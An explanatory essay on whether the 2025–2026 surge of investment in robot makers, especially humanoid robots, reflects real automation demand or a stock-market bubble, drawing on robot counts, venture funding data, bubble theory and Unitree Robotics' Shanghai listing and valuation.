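# Robot investment: productivity prospects or a stock-market bubble?

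## What investors are buying and what factories already use

In 2025 and again in 2026, shareholders, venture capital funds and large companies invested record amounts in firms that make robots or the software that controls them. Much of the excitement is about humanoid robots, which have a roughly human upper body and arms and move on legs or wheels. Their makers want them to do many different jobs. Factories do most of their automated work with an older kind of machine, the industrial robot, which is typically a jointed arm that stands in one place. Investors and officials disagree about how much of the new money reflects real demand for automation and how much comes from people who hope to sell their shares at a higher price.

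### Five million robots already at work

The standard count of industrial robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which collects data from nearly all suppliers. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook (Müller, 2025), counts a machine only if it runs automatically, moves in at least three axes and can be reprogrammed without mechanical changes. This definition includes a welding arm in a car plant but excludes a wheeled cart that carries shelves around a warehouse and a loader that works as part of one particular machine tool.

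Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation by the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. For every country except Japan, the statisticians estimate the number in use by adding up twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service at the end of its twelfth year. Müller notes that a pilot study in 2000 suggested a working life closer to 15 years, and that the low-cost robots of recent years may last less than five. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than 5 million.

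Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, up 11% after three years of totals between 541,000 and 553,000. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. Its installations rose by about 59,000, nearly all of the global increase, so installations in the rest of the world combined barely changed. US installations rose 12% to almost 38,500, overtaking Japan's, which fell 19%. Germany's fell 8%. Growth within China was broad, with carmakers installing 38% more robots than in 2024 and the metal and machinery industry 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

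The International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year after 2026. Its last forecast, made in 2025, was too low at 575,000 installations for that year, even though its forecasts rest partly on the opinions of robot makers and their larger customers, who might be optimistic. Conventional robots look like a solid machinery business with a long record of growth, some flat years, and a heavy dependence on one country.

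### What the makers of humanoids promise

An industrial robot is cheap compared with the work of fitting it to a job. Someone has to design the gripper, the safety equipment and a way to feed in the parts, then write and test the program. Specialist firms called system integrators do this work, and Müller says they are often the bottleneck, especially for small manufacturers. Müller adds that the share of companies using robots is still rather small.

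Humanoid makers propose to avoid the cost of a new installation for each job. Doors, stairs, shelves, hand tools and workbenches suit the human body, so a machine of about the same shape could in principle use them as they are. If it could also learn new tasks quickly, its owner could move it from one job to another. Takayuki Ito, then president of the International Federation of Robotics, argued in the federation's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) that demand for a quick, universal helper is evident because our surroundings fit the human body. He also called mass adoption uncertain and expected humanoids to complement existing robots, not replace them.

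The case for a human-shaped robot is strongest where people already do the work by hand. It is much weaker on a line that engineers have laid out around fixed arms, because a humanoid has to compete with those arms. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) lists the criteria for that comparison as cycle times, energy consumption, maintenance costs, safety and durability. For filling labour gaps, it instead calls for human-level dexterity and productivity.

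Companies and forecasters are making large promises about humanoid robots. Tesla aims to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year, according to *State of Robotics* (2026), a survey by F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics. Agility Robotics says its humanoid, Digit, costs it $10 to $12 an hour to run, and projects that this will fall to $2 or $3. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026), written for another venture firm, repeats those figures but warns that they come from a seller preparing to list on the stock market. The market research firm Berg Insight forecasts shipments of 26 million humanoids a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026).

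That last figure is 43 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Humanoid makers shipped a little over 38,000 machines in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported by HumanoidMegaHub. If shipments for the full year reach about 55,000, they would have to grow by about 55% a year for fourteen years to meet Berg Insight's forecast. Small industries have sometimes grown that fast for a while, but fourteen years is a long time to sustain that rate.

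### How much money, and for which robots

Venture capital is money that specialist funds put into young, unlisted companies in return for a stake. According to two widely repeated figures, robotics and "physical AI" companies raised $33.4 billion of it in the first half of 2026, compared with $28.7 billion in all of 2025. *AI狂潮下一个风口来了！* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, attributes both figures to PitchBook, a company that tracks private deals.

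What PitchBook counts as a robot matters a good deal here. Its analyst Javaheri (2026), in *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, divides the 2025 money into eight segments, and the largest is defence and security, with $8 billion. Drones alone took $6.2 billion, more than the whole industrial segment, which raised $5.9 billion. Consumer robots followed with $5.3 billion, software and AI with $3.4 billion, medical robots with $1.9 billion, components with $1.5 billion and warehouse robots with $1.2 billion. Farm and food robots account for the small remainder. (Javaheri's total for 2025 is $27.7 billion, a billion less than the later figure, presumably because some deals came to light afterwards.)

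PitchBook has no separate segment for humanoids, so its total doesn't show how much investment went to them. It classifies the humanoid maker Galbot under industrial robots, its rival Robotera under companion robots, and Generative Bionics, an Italian humanoid start-up, under drones. F-Prime groups humanoids with the general-purpose AI models meant to control robots. Companies in this category raised $6.1 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2024 and $0.1 billion in 2021. That was 30% of the $20.4 billion F-Prime counted for all robotics. Its figures cover the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not China, which is home to a large share of the world's humanoid makers.

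No comparable breakdown has appeared for 2026, but the biggest deals suggest that defence still receives a large share of the investment. 金融界 lists $5 billion for the weapons maker Anduril and $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships. If PitchBook counts both, as its categories imply, they make up about a fifth of the $33.4 billion. Skild AI raised $1.4 billion and Physical Intelligence about $1 billion; both write control software for many kinds of robot.

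Other totals differ mainly because their compilers define the category differently. *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) includes self-driving vehicles and aerospace. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) cites a later F-Prime count. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* gives figures from Crunchbase, another deal database, for a narrower group of robotics start-ups.

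| Count | What it covers | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PitchBook, via 金融界 | Robotics and physical AI, defence included | January–June 2026 | $33.4 billion |
| AsiaAI.FYI | Robotics, self-driving vehicles, aerospace, industrial automation | January–June 2026 | $47.4 billion |
| F-Prime, via Faisal | Robotics, self-driving vehicles included | January–September 2026 | $50.7 billion |
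| Crunchbase, via Institutional Investor | Robotics start-ups | July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Self-driving cars alone can move these totals by a third. Waymo, the robotaxi company, raised $16 billion early in 2026, by F-Prime's account.

Investment in robotics rose along with venture capital generally. Axios (2026) reports that American companies across all industries raised $412.7 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, 29% more than in all of 2025. Global robotics funding rose 16% over the same periods. The comparison is rough because one figure is American and the other global, but it is hard to argue from these numbers that investors singled out robots in 2026, since they were putting much more money into almost everything involving AI.

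### Funding beside sales

For comparison, the International Federation of Robotics estimated in January 2026 that customers install a record $16.7 billion worth of industrial robots a year. It did not say which year the figure covers, but the edition of Müller's yearbook that was current at the time covers market value up to 2024. The federation extrapolates the figure from prices in five large countries.

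The federation's figure almost certainly covers the robots alone. Its equivalent figure for 2018 was $16.5 billion, and it said that software, peripherals and systems engineering would raise the total to about $50 billion (Electronics360, 2019). If that ratio still holds, factories spend around $50 billion a year on complete robot systems. So venture funds put twice as much into robotics in six months as factories spend on the robots alone in a year, but less than factories spend on complete systems in a year.

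Customers paid the $16.7 billion for machines they expected to use, while investors paid the $33.4 billion for a share of profits that mostly do not exist yet. A good part of the investors' money went to drones that factories will not buy. If investors want to earn 10% a year indefinitely on their $33.4 billion, their companies have to earn them about $3.3 billion a year. At a profit margin of 10%, that takes $33 billion of yearly sales, twice the present market for industrial robots. This estimate covers only six months of funding and leaves out the founders and earlier investors, who own much of the same companies and also want a return.

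### The warning from Beijing

China's government has promoted humanoid robots more than most, but on 27 November 2025 its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), used the word "bubble" about them. *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, called this a rare official expression of concern. The agency's spokesperson, Li Chao, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and warned of a glut of near-identical products that would squeeze out research.

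Li said humanoids had "yet to fully mature in terms of technological pathways, business models and application scenarios", according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). That is milder than some press accounts, which say the agency found few proven uses for the machines. Li also promised more support for the industry, along with technical standards and rules for companies entering and leaving it. The same report cites a state research centre's forecast that China's market for "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in physical machines, will reach 400 billion yuan (about $56.5 billion) in 2030.

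Li was worried that too many companies were making the same thing, which is a different problem from overpriced shares. The two often occur together, because easy money lets so many companies start. Fortune China's *中国警告:人形机器人行业存在泡沫风险* (2025) recalls the country's earlier rushes into bike-sharing and semiconductors, many of which ended with the smaller firms going under. Shares in UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, rose more than 4% the day after Li's warning, apparently because investors thought a shake-out would help the survivors.

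### Useful machines and good investments

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash that a company will pay out. The share's fundamental value is what that cash is worth today. Money that arrives later is worth less. For example, a buyer who can earn 10% a year elsewhere should pay only about $39 now for $100 due in ten years. Analysts can estimate fundamental value within a tolerable range for a company with steady profits. But nearly all of a humanoid robot maker's cash would come far in the future, so a small change in the guess about 2035 changes the estimate greatly.

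Speculation means buying shares mainly in the hope of reselling them at a higher price, regardless of what the company may eventually pay out. A bubble forms when such buying pushes prices above any reasonable estimate of fundamental value.

Productivity is the amount a business produces for the labour and equipment it uses, and most statistics measure it as output per hour of labour. A robot that takes over an hour of someone's work raises that figure straight away, but the factory is better off only if the saving exceeds the cost of buying the robot, fitting it to the job and keeping it running.

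Whether robots are useful and whether robot shares are worth their price are separate questions. If the machines are useful and the shares fairly priced, factories produce more and shareholders earn an ordinary return. If the machines are useful but the shares overpriced, factories still gain, while people who bought late lose money. Sarah Guo, founder of the venture firm Conviction, expects roughly this outcome. 金融界 quotes Guo predicting that the robot revolution will happen and that a lot of money will be lost. If the machines are useless and the shares overpriced, which is what people usually picture when they hear the word "bubble", the loss includes engineers' time as well as investors' money.

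Shares in a company can be fairly priced even if its machines turn out to be useless, and venture funds often buy such shares. A company with a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $1 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, is fairly priced at about $50 million, before any discount for the wait. It will probably fail, but investors who bought at that price will not have overpaid. A string of bankruptcies among robot makers would therefore not be enough to prove that there had been a bubble.

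A useful technology can also disappoint investors when competition passes the benefit on to customers. Industrial robots may be an example. Yearly installations grew 28%, from 422,000 in 2018 to 542,000 in 2024, while their estimated value rose only from $16.5 billion to $16.7 billion. The average price per robot therefore fell from about $39,000 to about $31,000, before adjusting for inflation. Part of the drop probably reflects the shift towards China and its cheaper domestic brands, since North American buyers still paid around $61,000 per robot in 2025, based on order figures in DBusiness' *Robot Orders Surged 6.6% in 2025 on Strong Investment in Automation*. But manufacturers as a group supplied factories with over a quarter more robots for almost no extra revenue. Competition among the more than 150 companies with similar humanoids to sell could easily have the same effect.

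## What financial theory counts as a bubble

To call robot shares a bubble is to claim that their prices exceed their fundamental value, which requires some estimate of that value. For a young company, one reasonable estimate can be several times another. This is partly why economists still disagree about whether the internet boom of the late 1990s was a bubble.

### Small changes in growth, large changes in price

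Economists write fundamental value as a formula. If D₁ is next year's dividend, D₂ the one after, and so on, and r is the discount rate, meaning the yearly return available elsewhere at similar risk, the price should be

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If dividends grow at a constant rate g forever, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(r − g), which economists call the Gordon growth formula. It holds only if g is below r.

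Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 a share next year and r is 10%. If its dividends grow 2% a year, the share is worth $12.50. If they grow 3% a year, it is worth $14.29, or 14% more. Raising growth from 8% to 9% doubles the price, from $50 to $100, because it halves the gap between r and the growth rate, g.

No company can grow 9% a year forever, so analysts usually assume some years of fast growth and then a slower rate, but the valuation still depends heavily on their assumptions. For example, a humanoid maker might have yearly sales of $100 million and pay no dividends for ten years. Its yearly sales would reach $2.9 billion after ten years if they grew 40% a year, and $5.8 billion if they grew 50%. With the same profit margin and later growth, the ‌company would be worth twice as much today under the faster forecast. If the forecaster also raised the eventual margin from 5%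 to 10%, it would be worth four times as much. Investors with only a few years of accounts cannot rule out either forecast.

### Why uncertainty can justify a high price

Uncertainty about how fast a company will grow can make its shares more valuable. In the earlier example, the company will pay $1 next year and r is 10%. If growth is certain to be 4%, the share is worth $16.67. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 8%, the average is still 4%, but the share is worth $10 in one case and $50 in the other, or $30 on average. This is because faster growth adds much more to the share's value than slower growth takes away. Investors who own many different shares can therefore have a sound reason to pay 80% more for the company whose growth is uncertain.

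Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this reasoning to defend prices that almost everyone now regards as absurd. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then was back at 1,114 in October 2002. Critics had argued that internet companies' profits would have to grow implausibly fast to justify such prices, but Pástor and Veronesi replied that this treated growth as known. With a discount rate of 20%, a price of 50 times next year's dividend requires growth of 18% if investors are sure of it. If growth could lie anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, average growth of 13.06% justifies the same price.

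The arithmetic is right, but the price depends heavily on the best outcomes. Dividend growth rates in that example range from about 6% to just under 20%, and the top tenth of that range accounts for about two-thirds of the price. In those cases dividends grow forever at almost the discount rate, which no real company could manage.

Pástor and Veronesi's full model lets a company's unusual profits fade slowly and assumes that new competition will wipe them out, after 20 years on average. At the peak, Nasdaq companies had a market value of 8.55 times their book value, the amount their accounts recorded as belonging to shareholders. Suppose investors expected these companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, and wanted an extra 3% a year for owning shares instead of safe bonds. If investors were certain about average profitability, the model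 would give a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points raises the ratio to 7.41, and 3.38 points raises it to the actual 8.55.

To judge whether 3.38 points was reasonable, Pástor and Veronesi looked at price volatility, since uncertain investors revise their estimates a lot when news arrives. The model implied yearly volatility of 46.7%. Actual Nasdaq volatility was 41.5% in March 2000 and averaged 47.0% over the year. The match is close, but speculative trading also raises volatility, so it can't rule out a bubble. The model also fit Amazon and Priceline poorly. Under the profit assumption that worked for Yahoo and Cisco, explaining their prices required so much uncertainty that the two shares would have had volatilities of 147% and 192%. Pástor and Veronesi claimed only that irrationality was not needed to explain the prices, not that investors were fully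 rational.

### How prices can fall without anyone having been foolish

If uncertainty raises prices relative to profits, learning more should lower that ratio. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concludes that the price-to-earnings ratios of AI shares (market value divided by yearly profit) should therefore fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices could rise and then collapse. In its model, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. A few small companies try it while everyone else watches, and if the results are good enough, the whole economy switches to it permanently.

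At first, the technology's failure would hurt only those few companies. Investors with a spread of shares would hardly notice, so they demand little extra return for the risk. Good results then raise the share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology, and investors can't escape that risk by owning a spread of shares. They demand a higher return, so r rises and prices fall, and the shares can crash just as the technology succeeds.

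Investors in the model never expect the crash, because they don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology. Historians see the pattern repeatedly because they study the technologies that were adopted. Pástor and Veronesi found the pattern they expected in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. For instance, Nasdaq's beta, a measure of how strongly shares move with the overall market, doubled between 1997 and 2002. But this evidence covers only two technological revolutions, and the model dates the internet's large-scale adoption to 2002, when prices hit bottom, so the timing is a weak test.

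### When optimists set the price

The rival explanation starts from disagreement among investors about what a share is worth. Suppose Ana thinks a robot maker's share is worth $60 and Ben thinks it is worth $40. If Ana has enough money to buy every share on offer, the price will be $60. Ben can push it down only by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If nobody will lend him shares, he stays out of the market. The economist Edward Miller made this argument in 1977. Bart and Masse (1981) summarise it in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, writing that the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority.

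*Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003), which builds on work by Harrison and Kreps, showed that a share's price can exceed even the optimists' valuation. For example, suppose the robot maker will pay $100 a share in two years if its product succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ana and Ben both put the chance of success at 50%, so each values the share at $50 (ignoring interest). In a year, a customer will publish the results of a trial. Both think the trial is equally likely to show that the robot is fast but unreliable or that it is reliable but slow.

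Ana believes speed matters most, and she will value the share at $70 if the robot is fast and $30 if it is slow. Ben cares about reliability, and he will value the share at $30 if the robot is fast and $70 if it is slow.

| Trial result | Ana's valuation | Ben's valuation | Price if nobody can sell short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast but unreliable | $70 | $30 | $70 |
| Reliable but slow | $30 | $70 | $70 |

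Whatever the trial's result, either Ana or Ben will be willing to pay $70. Ana can therefore buy the share today, keep it if she likes the result and sell it to Ben if she doesn't. Ben can do the same. If each stands for a large group of investors with plenty of money, they will bid the price up to $70 now, although everyone agrees that the expected payout is $50. The extra $20 is the value of being able to resell. If pessimists could sell short freely after the trial, their selling would remove most of that $20.

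In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, the groups disagree because each is overconfident in its own reading of the news. Because the extra value comes from reselling, high prices should go with heavy trading, as Scheinkman and Xiong (2004) stress in a survey of this research. After a company lists on the stock market, an agreement known as a lock-up usually prevents founders and early investors from selling for some months. In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong show that a bubble should be larger while few shares can trade, and that the price should drop when the lock-up ends. They note that internet shares behaved this way.

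Tests on ordinary shares have given mixed results. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006), in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*, pointed out that earlier researchers had tested disagreement or short-selling limits, but not the two together. They found significant overpricing in shares with both. But *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares analysts disagreed about more went on to earn higher returns, the opposite of what Miller predicted. Its measure of disagreement is meant to exclude the effect of uncertainty, so the results may depend on how researchers separate disagreement from uncertainty.

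Investors cannot short-sell shares in unlisted robot makers, which keeps pessimists out of the market entirely. But investors usually have to wait for a stock-market listing or a takeover to resell these shares, so the theory fits listed robot shares best.

### What usually follows a steep rise

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate who doubts that bubbles exist, has asked for a way to identify them before they burst. In response, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, divided American shares into 48 industries and looked for every case since 1928 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They excluded industries with fewer than ten companies, and required a gain of at least 50% over five years to avoid counting recoveries from a slump. That left 40 cases. They counted a case as a crash if prices fell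 by 40% or more from a peak within the following two years.

Fama was right about average returns. After the doubling, the shares gained 7% on average in the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. But 21 of the 40 industries crashed, and crashes were more likely after larger rises. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in 107 cases from other countries, where they used broader groups of companies.

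| Rise over two years | Crashed, United States | Crashed, other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All periods, whatever the rise | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Average returns look ordinary despite these odds because some industries never crashed and others rose further before crashing. The American industries that did crash gained another 30% on average before they peaked. Someone who bet against them as soon as they had doubled might have run out of money before the crash.

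Booms were more likely to end in a crash when volatility had increased, companies had issued many new shares, price rises had accelerated and younger companies' shares had risen more than those of older ones. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that survived, so a doubling of a robot maker's sales may not indicate whether a boom in robot shares will last.

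The 80% figure is based on 15 cases, and many of the cases are not independent. For example, four of the 40 were parts of the same technology boom in the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues also accept that a crash need not mean the earlier price was irrational, since investors may have had good reasons for optimism until they learned something disappointing. Their odds apply to groups of listed companies with monthly prices. Most humanoid makers are unlisted, so the table is of little use for judging them.

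### Which new technologies attract speculators

Most histories of bubbles cover only bubbles, which makes it hard to know whether the features they describe are also common in calmer times. Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, tried to fix this by starting with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. They took these from the literature on "long waves", slow cycles in economic activity that some economists connect with great inventions. Economists had picked the innovations for their importance, regardless of how related shares had performed, so the sample includes many that set off no speculation, such as insulin, which saved many children's lives.

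For each innovation, Goldfarb and Kirsch read newspapers and business histories to learn how people at the time expected to make money from it. They looked for share prices as well, and for the telephone they rebuilt an index from old Boston newspapers. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty** about who will profit from the technology and how. In the early days of radio, nobody knew whether the money would come from broadcasts, radio sets or transmitting equipment.
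- **Pure plays**, meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology. Without shares in such companies, investors have nothing to speculate in.
- **A persuasive story** that makes many investors expect the same future. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies listed their shares.
- **Inexperienced investors**, who tend to buy things they recognise and may assume that a useful product must be a profitable one.

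They illustrate the conditions with one technology in two cities. The inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and others like it, and rarely sold their shares. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies using the same system, and had up to two weeks to pay for them. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May, shares in the leading company lost £600,000 of value in three days.

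Goldfarb and Kirsch weaken their case by building part of their answer into the definition. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices took part and a recognisable story went with it, so their bubbles will always have both. A fairer test of their four conditions is whether prices rose and collapsed at all. The conditions don't guarantee that, and Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss technologies that seemed likely to have a bubble but never did. They also tried the framework on 30 more recent technologies that they hadn't used to build it, including the internet and keyhole surgery.

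Humanoid robots clearly meet at least two of the conditions. Nobody knows which companies will profit from them, or whether the money will come from selling machines, renting them out or supplying the software. The story is also easy to grasp, since anyone can watch a video of a robot folding laundry and imagine owning one. Few companies are pure plays. UBTech is close to one, while Tesla still depends mainly on cars. The involvement of professional investors does not rule out inexperience. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of all venture investments in 1990–94, but 40% by 2000.

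### Can a bubble pay for something useful?

Some economists think bubbles do more good than their reputation suggests. Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that financial manias have helped pay for the early spread of one major technology after another. Railways, for example, remained after their investors lost money. In a lecture excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Lunchtime Must-Read*, José Scheinkman also noted that high prices make investment in new technologies easier to finance, but he still recommended avoiding bubbles by limiting debt and making short selling easier.

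The best evidence on start-ups comes from Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*. They followed 12,285 American companies that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. The failure rate rose from 20% for companies funded in a fairly quiet quarter to 35% for those funded in a fairly busy one (the 25th and 75th percentiles by number of companies funded). But among the companies that reached the stock market, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors in busy quarters seem to have backed riskier ideas rather than merely become careless, since carelessness should have made the survivors worse too.

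To test whether exciting ideas attract money rather than the other way round, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities tend to put money into buyout and venture funds together, so venture capital can become plentiful for reasons unrelated to start-ups' ideas. The results were even stronger with this measure. Elsewhere, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf attribute the pattern to the fear that later funding will dry up. A company that needs many years of funding before it earns anything, such as a humanoid maker, is a poor investment if nobody will finance the later years, so very novel technologies may need a boom to get started.

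The main objection is that money and talent go to waste. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf could not calculate whether the bigger successes made up for the extra failures, and their results suggest that only the most experienced investors profited from the riskier bets. Their study also does not show what the engineers at the failed companies would otherwise have built. A boom is most useful when companies try different things, but the Chinese planning agency complained that humanoid makers' products were nearly identical.

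Large funding rounds may make this worse. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes research which found that fewer new start-ups got funding when a few investors concentrated huge sums on mature ones. A bubble can also set its technology back. After the London crash, the gas companies helped persuade Parliament to pass a law that slowed electric lighting. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York had lights.

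Robots also leave less behind than railways do. A railway line can serve its next owner for decades, while a cheap robot may wear out in under five years. If a humanoid boom ends badly, it will mostly leave behind designs, software, trained engineers and factories for motors and other parts. Those could be worth a lot, but their value depends on whether other companies can get them after the original companies fail.

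### Telling the two explanations apart for robots

If uncertainty about future profits explains high robot share prices, a believable range of future sales and margins should justify them. The range must not be so wide that it implies far more volatility than the shares show, which was the problem with Amazon and Priceline. Prices should respond mainly to news about future profits, such as repeat orders, reliability figures and production costs. As this evidence builds up, price-to-earnings ratios should fall, even for companies that do well.

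If the speculative explanation is right, prices should rise along with trading volume, and should be highest relative to profits where short selling is hardest. They should fall when borrowing shares gets easier, even if the business has not changed. Heavy share issues and unusually large gains for the newest companies would also be evidence of speculation, since both have tended to come before crashes.

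A crash alone would not show whether robot stocks had been in a bubble, though its circumstances might help. In Pástor and Veronesi's account, prices fall while factories are adopting robots widely, and the rest of the stock market falls too. A crash after a run of failed trials would fit either explanation. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that bubbles burst when events make the story behind them untenable, but disappointing trials would also lower a price that had been reasonable.

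The end of a lock-up, when insiders become free to sell their shares, is a cleaner test. Everyone knows the date in advance, and it has no bearing on whether a robot can do its job. If a robot maker's shares drop on that date even though insiders sell no more than expected, it would suggest that buyers had been paying extra because so few shares were for sale. Heavier insider selling than expected would be real news, since it may reveal that insiders are worried.

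## What share prices and funding rounds show

Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company that makes humanoid robots and robot dogs, listed its shares in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. It is one of the few humanoid makers that earn a profit, so investors can compare its share price with its earnings. Most of its rivals lose money or have never listed, so the evidence about their value is much weaker.

### Unitree's first months of trading

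Unitree offered about 40.45 million shares at 150.80 yuan each. The price was 219 times its yearly profit per share, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). Small investors oversubscribed the offer more than 8,000 times, China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026) reported.

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading. Investors allotted a standard lot of 500 shares had a paper gain of nearly 475,000 yuan each, a record for this kind of Chinese listing, writes Ma (2026) in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*. The shares closed that day at about 845 yuan, still 460% above the issue price. A week after the listing, they were 46% below their peak.

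| Date in 2026 | Price (yuan) | Value of all shares (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 445 |
| 19 August, close | 845 | 342 |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 | 239 |
| 15 October, lowest point | 404.03 | 163 |
| 10 November, day's high | 809 | 327 |
| 30 November, close | 811 | 328 |
| 1 December, midday | 747.12 | 302 |

The price then doubled from its October low in 18 trading days, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026). Within two weeks it fell again by about a quarter. On 23 November it rose more than 10% to 651.89 yuan, according to 卢's *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (2026), and a week later it was back above 800 yuan.

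On 30 November the Chinese government announced export controls on some items related to legged robots. In *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, 林 (2026) writes that Unitree earned more than 40% of its 2025 revenue abroad and that its shares had fallen almost 8%, to 747.12 yuan, by midday on 1 December. Investors who had bought at the issue price still had nearly five times their money, while those who had bought at the opening price had lost about a third.

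### How much profit the price requires

At the price of 26 August, Unitree's price-to-earnings ratio was about 877, compared with an industry average of 38.56. An investor can work out how much profit would have to grow for Unitree to reach the industry's ratio without its share price falling:

877 ÷ 38.56 ≈ 23

Unitree's profit would have to grow about 23-fold. If that took ten years, profit would grow about 37% a year, and shareholders would earn nothing unless the company paid dividends. For them to earn 10% a year without dividends, the share price would also have to rise 2.6-fold over the ten years, so profit would have to grow 59-fold, or about 50% a year.

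Unitree made a profit of 278 million yuan in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *宇树科技高开629%，总市值达4449亿* (2026). Under the more demanding calculation, its annual profit would have to reach about 16 billion yuan by 2036. Hikvision, a large surveillance-camera maker also based in Hangzhou, is roughly that profitable now, having earned 12.9 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. On 9 November, the two companies' market values were briefly within 5% of each other, although Unitree's profit was 3% of Hikvision's, based on figures from 王 (2026), in *宇树科技股价一度大涨15.74%，市值直逼“浙股一哥”，发生了什么*.

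The ratio of 877 overstates how expensive Unitree was, because a large one-off charge for share grants cut its 2025 profit. Excluding one-off items, Unitree earned 244 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 19% less than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). That implies an underlying profit of about 302 million yuan in the first half of 2025. If Unitree earned a similar amount in the second half of 2025, the August price was about 400 times that year's underlying profit.

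Unitree's reported profit in the twelve months to September 2026 works out at about 560 million yuan, twice the 2025 figure.

| Price and profit used | Price-to-earnings ratio | Yearly growth to hold the price for ten years | Yearly growth to return 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August price, reported 2025 profit | 877 | 37% | 50% |
| August price, estimated underlying 2025 profit | about 400 | 26% | 39% |
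| 1 December price, profit to September 2026 | about 540 | 30% | 43% |

All three versions require exceptional growth for a decade. Such growth is possible, since the chipmaker Nvidia increased its profit by about 60% a year in the decade to January 2025. But Unitree's profit would have to grow at close to that rate for a buyer of its shares to earn an ordinary return, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 17% lower than a year earlier. If Unitree issues more shares to pay for its expansion, total profit will have to grow even faster.

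Analysts have disagreed widely about what Unitree's shares are worth. The Japanese bank Nomura set a target price of 370 yuan, or 25 times the sales it expected per share in 2027. This implies sales of about 6 billion yuan that year, three and a half times those of 2025, yet the target was less than two-thirds of the August price. JPMorgan raised its target from 300 yuan to 995 on 25 October, citing progress shown at an industry conference and the speed at which Unitree had brought out a new model. It took both as signs that customers would adopt robots sooner. Estimates of fundamental value that can change this much in a day do little to anchor the share price.

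### Why Unitree's price is a distorted signal

Only 30.09 million of Unitree's 404.46 million shares, or 7.44%, could trade at first. The company's market value of 342 billion yuan at the end of the first day therefore applied the price of those shares to all its shares, most of which nobody was yet allowed to sell. Investors traded 85% of the tradable shares that day, for 23 billion yuan in total. The resale theory of bubbles predicts heavy trading when the supply of shares is small, but many investors selling shares they had won in the allocation lottery to take their profits would produce the same pattern.

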